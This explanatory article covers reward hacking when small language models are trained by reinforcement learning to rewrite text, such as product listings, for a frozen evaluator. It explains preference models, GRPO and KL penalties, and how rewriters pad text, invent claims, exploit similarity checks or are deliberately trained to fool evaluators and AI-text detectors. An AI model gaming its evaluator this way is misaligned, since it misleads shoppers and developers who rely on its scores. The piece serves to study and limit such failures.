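# Training small language models to rewrite text for a fixed evaluator: reward hacking, detection and limits

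## A rewriter, a fixed evaluator and the gap between score and quality

A text rewriter is a language model that takes a piece of text and returns a changed version of it. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a numerical reward and training makes the kinds of output that earn higher rewards more likely. The reward may come from another automated system, such as a model that predicts human preferences, a chatbot instructed to give grades, a classifier or a search engine. Training then pushes up that system's score, but the text may not improve. When the score rises by means that leave the text no better, researchers call it reward hacking. Even small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), can learn to reward hack.

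The setup consists of a source text, a rewriter and an evaluator. The evaluator is frozen, meaning it does not change while the rewriter trains. Its score is called the proxy score because it stands in for the text's true quality, which is harder to measure.

*E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) paired each shopper's request with ten Amazon listings and had a language model rank them, as an AI shopping assistant would. A rewriter then changed the description of one product, and the same model ranked the ten again. The score was the number of places the product gained or lost. The rewriter did not see the request, since a seller cannot know what future shoppers will ask. One of the requests is for a toaster that will not ruin the toast or throw it on the floor, and one of the listings is a T-fal toaster with a "high-lift system", six browning levels and a defrost setting.

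Bagga and colleagues prompted large off-the-shelf models instead of training a small one, but their setup also paired a rewriter with a fixed evaluator. Rewriting did not always help. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5 moved listings up by 0.56 places on average across five ranking models, while GPT-4o-mini moved them down by 0.36. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) let AI agents choose among eight products in a mock shop and had another model make small edits to one product's description. That product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, although only a quarter of the experiments showed a significant gain. Neither result shows that buyers got a better product, and Bagga and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rank does not establish higher satisfaction.

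### How an evaluator arrives at its number

A preference model, also known as a reward model, starts from pairs of texts. An annotator reads two versions and marks the better one. Developers then take a language model, replace its usual output with a single number r, and fit it to the annotators' choices with a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

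Suppose the old toaster description, B, scores 1 and the rewrite, A, scores 2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people would choose the rewrite 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the annotator's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. If the choice was B, training pushes the two scores towards each other.

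The predicted win rate depends only on the gap between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would yield the same 73%, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score has no meaning as a probability. If a rewriter's average score rises by 3 points, its predicted win rate over its earlier texts is therefore 95%, even if no person has compared any of those pairs.

The formula also rests on four assumptions listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026): preferences are transitive, one number determines them, only the difference between scores counts, and each comparison is independent of the others. These assumptions often fail in practice. For example, one shopper cares about looks and another about reliability, but the preference model has to combine both into one score.

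An LLM judge is a general language model that assesses texts by following written instructions, without being fitted to the task. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes three formats: grading one text at a time, choosing between two, and ordering a list. The shopping assistant is a judge that orders a list. Judges are noisier than preference models, which normally return the same number for the same text. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put identical comparisons to two OpenAI models 50 times each. The verdict flipped 13.6% of the time on average, and 56% of the time on one question. This noise slows a rewriter's training more than it protects the judge from being exploited, because training averages over many scores and any consistent bias remains in the average.

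A classifier learns from single texts with labels, such as "human" and "machine-written", and returns the probability of a label. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that rewrites offensive arguments and is rewarded partly by a classifier that checks whether an edit keeps the meaning. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a rewriter that has reached 0.99 has almost nothing left to gain, whereas a preference model's score has no such upper limit.

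### Why the score and the quality come apart

An evaluator that learned from examples is reliable mainly on texts that resemble them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how reinforcement learning weakens this resemblance. Annotators usually compare outputs of the starting model, and the evaluator learns from their comparisons. Reinforcement learning then changes the model, and after a while its outputs look little like the ones the annotators saw. The score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. Ackermann and colleagues show that more annotation of the same kind does not solve this, because even with unlimited comparisons, the evaluator that best fits the starting model's texts is generally not the one that best fits the later texts.

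Length is the standard example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which the longer answer in the training data is always the better one. The preference model learns that longer is better and keeps giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping anybody. Suppose annotators mostly chose toaster descriptions with more specifications. A rewriter could then list forty, although no annotator ever judged a description with that many. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found odder errors in real preference models. Some highly ranked ones gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

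Freezing the evaluator keeps such gaps in place. A phrasing that earns undeserved points early in training earns them just as reliably thousands of steps later, and the optimiser can exploit the flaw using the scores alone. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend collecting fresh human feedback at intervals and training a new preference model on it. This is expensive and slow, so much training uses a fixed evaluator instead.

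A frozen evaluator doesn't always fail, though. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write solutions to mathematics problems. The reward came from a frozen judge without access to the correct answers, calibrated beforehand so that about 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8 should be right. After 100 steps, accuracy on a standard test had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a run rewarded from the answer key, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. But 100 steps is a short run, and mathematical answers are right or wrong, unlike product descriptions. The judge also overestimated the chance of a correct answer on problems that the starting model mostly failed, putting it at 0.28 on average when the true figure was 0.17.

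### Improvement, hacking, over-optimisation and adversarial examples

In a training log, a rising score looks much the same whatever caused it. Suppose the new toaster description explains that the high-lift lever raises small slices clear of the slots. If that is true, the shopper who was worried about toast on the floor has learned something useful, and the higher rank is a real improvement. If the rewriter instead adds "widely regarded as the best choice in its class" to every listing and the ranking model moves those listings up, that is reward hacking, because the higher rank comes from a phrase that tells the shopper nothing.

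The formal definitions are stricter than this everyday sense, and they differ from each other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. It also called a proxy "unhackable" if a higher expected proxy score can never go with a lower expected true reward, and proved that across all possible randomised policies this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless as a target. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sought a definition that fits actual practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The first condition excludes cases such as a reward that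 was the opposite of the goal from the start. Under the second, a rewriter that pads its listings but still leaves them somewhat better than before would not count as hacking. The everyday sense is more useful for rewriting, since a seller or a reader would still want to know about the padding. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) leans towards this wider sense, describing models that maximise a proxy without fulfilling the intent of the task.

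Over-optimisation is a stage of training that begins, in Gao and colleagues' usage, when optimising too hard against a fixed learned model starts to harm the true objective. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes it more sharply, as the stage where a further rise in the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. Hacking can begin well before that. While the toaster descriptions are gaining both useful facts and empty praise, their overall quality may still be rising, and over-optimisation begins only when the praise starts to displace the facts.

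An adversarial example is a single input altered to fool a model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes such inputs as similar to the original sample but able to change the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. Preference models have adversarial examples too. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a form of instability in which an edit that preserves the meaning reverses which of two answers scores higher. Finding an adversarial example usually requires a new search for every input, whereas a trained rewriter stores a learned way of rewriting in its weights, so its owner can apply it to new listings without consulting the evaluator.

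Bukharin and colleagues compared an older attack, which swaps words for synonyms, with an 8-billion-parameter policy trained to write answers from scratch. They rewarded the policy for answers that scored high on the target preference model and low on a second one. An attack succeeded if the target scored its answer above another answer that was rated higher by a much larger "gold" model, which stood in for people. The synonym method succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts with 50 attempts at each, while the trained policy succeeded on all of them with four attempts at each. A rewriter has less freedom than that policy because its text must stay recognisably close to the source, but it can also reuse what it has learned.

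### By accident and on purpose

Two quite different situations share the same mathematics of maximising an expected score within some limit. In one, a developer wants better texts and trains against an evaluator because nothing more direct is available. *StoryLens* (2026) trains a rewriter to adapt stories to a reader's taste. It uses GRPO, a method that samples several rewrites and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and it penalises rewrites shorter than 0.7 or longer than 1.3 times the original. *TAPR* (2026) trains a rewriter to improve prompts and uses two different models as judges to dilute the bias of either. Hacking in such projects is accidental, and the developer has every means of limiting it, including changing the reward, stopping the run early, retraining the evaluator or paying people to read the outputs.

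In the other situation, an outsider wants the score itself. A seller profits from a higher rank whether or not the description has improved, so hacking the evaluator is one way to succeed. Whoever runs the evaluator sets most of the limits, and can restrict the number of queries, replace the model or add checks. In NIST's terms, the outsider may have only query access, meaning they can submit texts and see the results, and may know almost nothing about the system (a "black-box" attack, as opposed to a "white-box" attack with full knowledge). The outsider does control the meaning constraint, the requirement that the rewrite say the same thing as the original, and a dishonest seller can loosen it.

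In the same experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, the policy trained to attack succeeded on 100% of test prompts, while an ordinary policy trained for three times too long succeeded on 7.6%. Rates of accidental hacking are therefore a poor guide to what a determined outsider could achieve. Such an effort need not end in deception, though. Bagga and colleagues asked their ranking models to flag misleading descriptions, then optimised a prompt that began by demanding extreme superlatives. The share of flagged listings fell from 100% to below 8%, the rank improved, and the prompt drifted towards sober, factual prose. They took this as a sign that the gains came from better content. However, the ranking models themselves did the flagging, so the optimisation was also putting pressure on the flag rate.

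Developers most often limit KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the starting model. To estimate it, they sample many texts from the trained policy, divide each text's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is measured in nats. At zero, the two models behave identically. At 1 nat, the typical output is about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the starting model, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, which keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the evaluator is reliable. Aouad and colleagues show that the safe amount of divergence depends partly on how many comparisons were used to train the preference model.

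KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved from its starting model. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move far in directions that affect neither the score nor the quality, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. A rewriter that invents a five-year guarantee for the toaster may also have moved very little, if the starting model was already inclined to invent one. Only a meaning constraint compares the rewrite with the original listing.

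## How reinforcement learning turns an evaluator's scores into a rewriter

Training starts from a language model that can already produce a passable rewrite. The model generates several versions of a text, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model. This cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. At this stage nobody shows the model a good rewrite or explains why one version scored higher than another.

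### One training step

The rewriter produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so eight runs on the T-fal toaster listing give eight different rewrites. One might open with the high-lift lever, and another might add a sentence of praise.

The evaluator scores each finished rewrite, and the training algorithm converts the scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better or worse a rewrite scored than expected for that listing. With raw scores, even clumsy rewrites of some listings would look like successes, because some products rank high however a seller describes them.

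The update itself follows a simple rule:

change in parameters ∝ average over the group of [advantage × gradient of log π(rewrite | original)]

Here π(rewrite | original) is the probability that the rewriter would produce this rewrite from this original, which is the product of the probabilities of the rewrite's tokens. The gradient is a list of how much the logarithm of that probability would change with a tiny change in each parameter. A positive advantage moves the parameters to make the rewrite more likely, and a negative one moves them to make it less likely.

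In the simplest version, every token in a rewrite gets the same advantage. If a clear sentence about the lever raises the toaster's rank, the update also reinforces an irrelevant adjective elsewhere in the rewrite. Over thousands of listings, that adjective appears in both high-scoring and low-scoring rewrites, so its effects mostly cancel out. Training ends up reinforcing whatever reliably accompanies a higher score, whether that is a useful fact or a phrase that exploits a flaw in the evaluator.

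This rule uses only the rewriter's gradient. The evaluator supplies one number per text, and the calculation is the same whether that number comes from a neural network, a search engine or a person. Anyone who can query an evaluator often enough can therefore train against it without seeing its parameters. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer mathematics problems with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. Each run had 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem, so the judge graded 76,800 answers per run. Access to the evaluator's gradients could make the search more direct by indicating which changes to a text would raise its score. Without them, the rewriter has to find such changes by sampling.

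After the update, the changed model produces new rewrites and the cycle repeats. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much this fresh sampling matters in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), using a 1.3-billion-parameter model that answers mathematics problems. They trained one copy on correct answers from the starting model and another on correct answers it generated itself as training progressed. The two performed about equally well early on, but the second did clearly better later, once it had changed more from the starting model.

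### How much one success counts

DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in the same work. It computes the advantage of rewrite i from the scores of its own group:

advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the evaluator gives 1 to a rewrite that lifts the toaster into the top three and 0 to any other, and it accepts one rewrite in a group of eight. The mean score is 0.125, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.875. Dividing that sum by seven (one less than the group size, as is usual for a sample) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.354. The accepted rewrite's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each rejected one gets −0.35. If the evaluator accepts seven, the standard deviation stays the same but the mean rises to 0.875, so each accepted rewrite gets 0.35.

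| Accepted out of eight | Advantage of each accepted rewrite | Advantage of each rejected rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

Some descriptions of GRPO divide by eight instead of seven when calculating the standard deviation. The values for accepted rewrites in the first and third rows are then 2.65 and 0.38, still a ratio of seven to one.

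A lone success therefore gets seven times the reinforcement of a common one, regardless of why it succeeded. If seven honest rewrites fail and the eighth succeeds by inventing an award, that rewrite gets the 2.47. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that algorithms of this kind treat the reward as correct, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited their judges only on hard problems, where few answers earn a reward.

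The model's update depends on the whole group of rewrites, not just the advantage of a single one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the combined update for a group of G outputs when k of them succeed. Its direction runs from the average failure to the average success, and its size is multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k)) / G. For a group of eight, this factor is 0.50 when four succeed and 0.33 when one or seven do. A group with one success therefore produces a smaller overall update than an evenly split group, but all of its positive reinforcement goes to a single text.

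When all eight outputs get the same reward, the group gives no training signal. If each output succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability p^8 + (1 − p)^8. If a rewriter can only get accepted by using a trick, and it uses that trick in 1% of its rewrites, 92% of its groups would give no signal. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success, but only if one appears in the group.

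When scores are continuous, dividing by the standard deviation also makes tiny differences count as much as large ones. Seven rewrites at 0.700 and one at 0.701 produce the same advantages as seven at 0 and one at 1, since only the relative spacing of the scores matters. The updates therefore do not shrink as a classifier's score nears its ceiling of 1. The tiny differences that remain may be noise, which GRPO magnifies, or a consistent quirk of the classifier, which it keeps reinforcing.

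### PPO, RLOO and contrastive policy gradient

Other algorithms differ mainly in what they compare each score with. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the older standard, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the score and uses that prediction instead of a group average. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each output with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. Contrastive policy gradient, which *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses to train against an LLM judge, learns from pairs of outputs, treats each whole text as a single action and needs no critic.

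The critic adds to the memory PPO needs. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out that PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the policy, a copy of the starting model, the critic and the evaluator. They also doubt that language models need a critic, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens and the evaluator scores only finished texts. Across their combinations of model and dataset, a simpler algorithm had win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's. They tested models that write answers and summaries, but the argument should carry over to rewriters, which also start from a pretrained model and receive one score per text.

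RLOO is especially close to GRPO. Bay and Yearick prove that subtracting the group mean gives RLOO's advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, or seven eighths for a group of eight. RLOO also gives a lone success among eight outputs seven times the advantage of a success in a group where seven succeed (1.00 against 0.14), so the imbalance comes from the subtraction. GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds extra weight for lopsided groups compared with evenly split ones. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the remaining differences in practice are where the KL penalty enters and whether the algorithm clips its updates. Clipping removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set proportion, often about 20%, before the policy produces a new batch. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time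 and that switching it off did not noticeably harm learning.

### The objective and the KL penalty

An algorithm that only raised the score would have no reason to keep the rewriter's language anywhere near normal. The usual objective therefore has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is an original text, y is a rewrite sampled from the trained policy π, and r(x, y) is the evaluator's score. E is the average over originals and rewrites. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and β is a number the developer chooses. The first term trains the policy to produce rewrites that the evaluator scores highly. The second term, the KL divergence, keeps the policy close to the reference model's way of writing. If β is zero, training optimizes only the score, while a very large β leaves the policy almost unchanged.

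For a single rewrite, the objective amounts to replacing the score with

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Suppose β is 0.04 and training has made a toaster description about 22,000 times as probable as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is 0.4. This is severe if the evaluator scores from 0 to 1, because the description would have to score 0.4 higher to earn the same reward as one whose probability had not changed. The same penalty would make little difference with a preference model whose scores range over 30 points. The effect of a given β therefore depends on the range of the evaluator's scores.

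GRPO leaves the penalty out of the reward and adds it instead to the quantity that training minimises, so β is weighed against advantages measured in standard deviations, not against points on the evaluator's scale. The logarithm above can be negative for an individual token, although the divergence as a whole never is. For GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* replaces that logarithm with u − ln(u) − 1, where u is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This estimate is positive whenever the two probabilities differ. A token that has become twice as probable adds 0.19, and one that has become half as probable adds 0.31.

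Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial, because a model optimised against a preference model without it becomes less coherent. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many systems for training mathematical and logical reasoning now switch it off entirely. The reward in those systems often comes from comparing a final answer with an answer key, which stays accurate however strangely the model writes. A learned evaluator's scores may not stay accurate, so the newer practice is a weak reason to drop the penalty when training a rewriter against one.

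### PRewrite, an early rewriter

Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues (2024), in *PRewrite*, used this method for a benign purpose, improving the instructions that people give to language models. Their rewriter, PaLM 2-S, was the smaller of two Google models in the experiment. It rewrote a crude instruction, and a frozen task model followed the new version on a set of questions. The reward was the task model's performance against the reference answers. They trained the rewriter with PPO and a KL penalty, and treated the task model as a black box.

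On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the initial instruction was little more than the word "SOLUTION", and the task model got 29.9% of the answers right. The trained rewriter changed the instruction to "Solve the problem by following the steps in the SOLUTION." Accuracy rose to 52.0%, and to 53.6% when Kong and colleagues sampled ten rewrites and kept the best performer on separate development questions. With the larger PaLM 2-L as the task model, the sampling version raised accuracy from 37.0% to 83.8%. On a sentiment classification task, the initial score of 96.3% left little room to improve, and it rose to 96.5%.

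A third task shows how a rewriter adapts to the way its reward is measured. On a set of factual questions, the rewriter turned "Answer the question" into a long instruction that limited answers to 15 words and ruled out extraneous information. The share of correct answers rose from 24.1% to 29.3%. The metric counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so much of the gain may have come from trimming answers that already contained the right name. Users who want short answers would consider this an improvement, but it does not mean the task model got better at finding the facts.

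The rewritten instructions were always readable. RLPrompt, an earlier system that also used reinforcement learning, often produced gibberish that was still effective. Kong and colleagues credit both the KL penalty and their more capable starting model for the difference, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Composite rewards and the meaning constraint

PRewrite did not need a separate check on meaning, because an instruction that lost the point of the task would have produced wrong answers and a low reward. Most rewriters have no such safeguard. A model that ranks product listings sees only the new description, and cannot tell that the old one made no mention of a five-year guarantee. Developers therefore often add a second term to the reward:

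reward = score + w × similarity

The similarity usually comes from an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Comparing the lists for the original and the rewrite gives a value near 1 if they closely agree. The weight w sets how much similarity counts relative to the score. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) sets w to 0.1 for a rewriter that evades AI-text detectors. With that weight, if a rewrite raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7 while similarity falls from 0.95 to 0.65, the score adds 0.2 to the reward and the similarity term subtracts 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the reward rises by 0.17. Even a fall in similarity from 1 to 0 would lower the reward by only 0.1, so any larger gain in score outweighs the complete loss of the original meaning. With w at 1, the rewrite in the first example would lower the reward by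 0.1.

The right weight also depends on how much each term varies, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If the similarities of eight rewrites all lie between 0.93 and 0.97, a weight of 0.1 means that differences in similarity can change the reward by at most 0.004, so the rewriter trains almost entirely on the score. One remedy is to standardise each term within the group before adding them, as *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does for a rewriter of web pages. Similarity then has as much influence as the score even if it varies little, but trivial differences in similarity count heavily in groups where every rewrite has kept the meaning.

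A hard filter instead gives the lowest possible reward to any rewrite whose similarity to the original falls below a floor, however well it scores. With a floor of 0.90, the toaster rewrite, at 0.65, would get that lowest reward. Above the floor, the filter treats similarities of 0.91 and 0.99 the same, so a rewriter that gains score by drifting from the original meaning will tend to settle just above the floor. Filters can also stall early training. If all eight rewrites in a group fail, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group, whereas a weighted term would still have favoured the least bad one. A developer can combine the two, using a floor to reject gross changes and a weighted term above it.

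Both arrangements are only as good as their similarity measure, which is another frozen model with its own weaknesses. Embeddings depend heavily on topic, so two toaster descriptions that differ only in whether the guarantee lasts one year or five can have nearly identical embeddings. The rewriter can exploit this weakness just as it exploits the main evaluator, since the similarity score and the evaluator's score both feed into the same reward. In Ranganath and Ramesh's tests, the rewrites kept an average similarity of 0.90, but a separate model that estimated whether the original and the rewrite each implied the other gave them 0.32, compared with 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases.

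A check that the rewrite keeps everything in the original will pass a listing that copies the old text in full and adds an invented award. Catching the invented award also requires checking that the original supports everything in the rewrite. An honest developer can include both checks, but a seller who only cares about rank has no reason to.

Some rewards also include terms for length or fluency. Length limits such as those in *StoryLens* block the easiest way to exploit an evaluator that favours long texts. Fluency terms often measure how much probability another language model assigns to the text. This overlaps with the KL penalty, since the reference model also assigns low probability to garbled sentences. Each extra term blocks some ways of raising the score without improving the text, but its weight has to be chosen, and the rewriter can learn to exploit the new term too.

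### Why a small model can be enough

A rewriter has less to learn than its results may suggest, because the original text already contains the product's features. Training has to change only how the model presents them, such as which feature comes first or how confident the tone is. A model with a few billion parameters can already write in many styles, and reinforcement learning makes it use the ones that score well more often.

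*DeepSeekMath* offers evidence that this is largely how the method works, using a 7-billion-parameter model that answers mathematics problems from scratch. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2%. DeepSeek's researchers then sampled many answers to each problem from the model before and after training. After training, the most common answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one answer was right had not improved. The model had become more consistent at giving correct answers, but could not solve problems it was previously unable to solve. The researchers suspected that their simple method of sampling answers was partly responsible, so the result is not a general limit on reinforcement learning. A rewriter, though, mostly needs to use an existing ability more consistently.

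Small models are also cheap to run. The 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter of Wu and colleagues costs about 0.7% as much as prompting a large commercial model for the same job. But a small model lacks knowledge to add to the text. If the evaluator gives higher scores to listings with many specifications and the original has three, the rewriter can supply a fourth only by repeating one or making one up, and the evaluator may accept either.

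The starting model still has to produce some rewrites worth reinforcing, and supervised warm-up helps with this. Before reinforcement learning begins, the developer collects original texts and good rewrites of them, often written by a larger model, and trains the small model to reproduce the rewrites token by token. This teaches it the form of the task, such as returning only the new text. It also makes successes common enough to learn from. If the evaluator accepts 1% of rewrites, 92% of groups of eight give no signal, but if warm-up raises the acceptance rate to 20%, only 17% give none. A model that already follows instructions well may not need this stage. Kong and colleagues, for example, only prompted theirs to rewrite the instruction.

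Warm-up passes on bad habits as well as good ones. If the larger model often ends listings with a line of empty praise, the small one will already produce such lines when reinforcement learning begins. Lyu and colleagues deliberately used warm-up to plant known tricks in their policies. The KL penalty does not discourage these habits, because the reference model is usually the model as it stood after warm-up, so a phrase that was already likely then can stay in the rewrites without being penalized.

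## What theory says about how far a score can be pushed

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which can be used to calculate the highest average score a policy can reach for a given amount of change from its starting model, whatever algorithm trains it. How true quality changes as the score rises depends on the kind of errors the evaluator makes. The mathematics is the same for a rewriter and for a model that writes answers from scratch.

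### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one original text x, the developer wants the policy π with the highest value of E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The solution multiplies the starting probability of each rewrite y by the exponential of its score divided by β:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible rewrites, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve this formula for the score, which gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z, and put the result into the objective. The objective then becomes

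β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a solution of the same form for a developer who fixes a KL budget instead of a penalty.

Suppose two toaster descriptions are equally likely at the start and score 1 and 2. With β at 0.5, the higher-scoring one ends up e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A description the starting model would never write stays at zero probability, however well it would score. Two descriptions with equal scores keep their original odds, so the penalty does not favour a useful fact over a line of empty praise that scores the same.

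### The square-root bound

How much can the average score rise for a given KL? The answer depends on how often the starting model already produces extreme scores. If its scores for a text have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's (statisticians call such scores sub-Gaussian), then for any policy

gain in average score ≤ σ × √(2 × KL).

For normally distributed scores, σ is the standard deviation. More generally, σ is a number for which the average of exp(t × (score − mean)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t.

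The proof uses a standard inequality, which bounds the average of any function f under the new policy by the KL plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Setting f to t × (score − mean), for any positive t, shows that t × gain is at most KL + t²σ²/2, so the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2 × KL)/σ gives the bound.

Normally distributed scores reach the ceiling of σ × √(2 × KL) exactly. Reweighting a normal distribution by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL between the old and new distributions is the squared shift divided by 2σ², or σ²/(2β²). Substituting this into the ceiling gives σ²/β, the same as the shift. A KL of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of 2 standard deviations and 8 nats allows 4, so doubling the gain requires four times the KL. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed this ceiling, because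 the ceiling depends only on the starting model's scores.

For a rewriter, σ is the spread of scores among its rewrites of the same original. If every version of the toaster listing ranks about the same, σ and the possible gain are both small, even if scores differ widely between products.

The bound is less informative for a classifier. A score between 0 and 1 always satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = 0.5, so at 2 nats the bound allows a gain of 1, which is the classifier's entire range. A direct calculation is more useful. If 1% of the starting model's rewrites use a phrase that the classifier always accepts, a policy that uses the phrase every time has a KL of ln(100), about 4.6 nats. A rarer phrase requires a larger KL, but the increase is only logarithmic, so a phrase that appears in one in a million rewrites requires 13.8 nats.

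### Best-of-n sampling

A seller can also raise a score without training anything, by sampling n rewrites, scoring them all and keeping the best. This too has a KL, because it makes high-scoring rewrites more likely than they were. Rank all the possible rewrites of a text by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample lands anywhere on this scale with equal probability. The best of n lands at position u with density n × u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

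KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The square-root bound then limits the gain to 1.92 standard deviations, and the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

| Samples scored | KL in nats | Bound on the gain (standard deviations) | Average gain with normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
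| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

Mroueh proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper limit in realistic conditions and becomes exact when no two texts share a score and scores vary continuously. Best-of-n improves the score by nearly as much as its KL allows. Reinforcement learning in practice does not come close to that limit. Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method is a poor guide to the other.

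### Errors unrelated to quality

To include quality in the calculation, suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with variance 1 across the starting model's rewrites. The score then has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. With a budget of 2 nats, the best policy raises the average score by 1.41 × √4, or 2.83.

Gao and colleagues show that such a gain divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. Here the variances are equal, so true quality accounts for half the gain and rises by 1.41. Optimising quality directly would have raised it by 2 with the same budget. Quality rises less when the evaluator is noisier. If the error had a variance of 3, the score would rise by 4 and quality by only 1.

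In this model, quality lags behind the score but never falls, however large the budget. Gao and colleagues saw quality decline in their experiments, so they concluded that some other kind of error must be involved.

### Heavy-tailed errors

An evaluator may very occasionally make an enormous mistake. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed scores, for which the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, for any target average score, some policy reaches it with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

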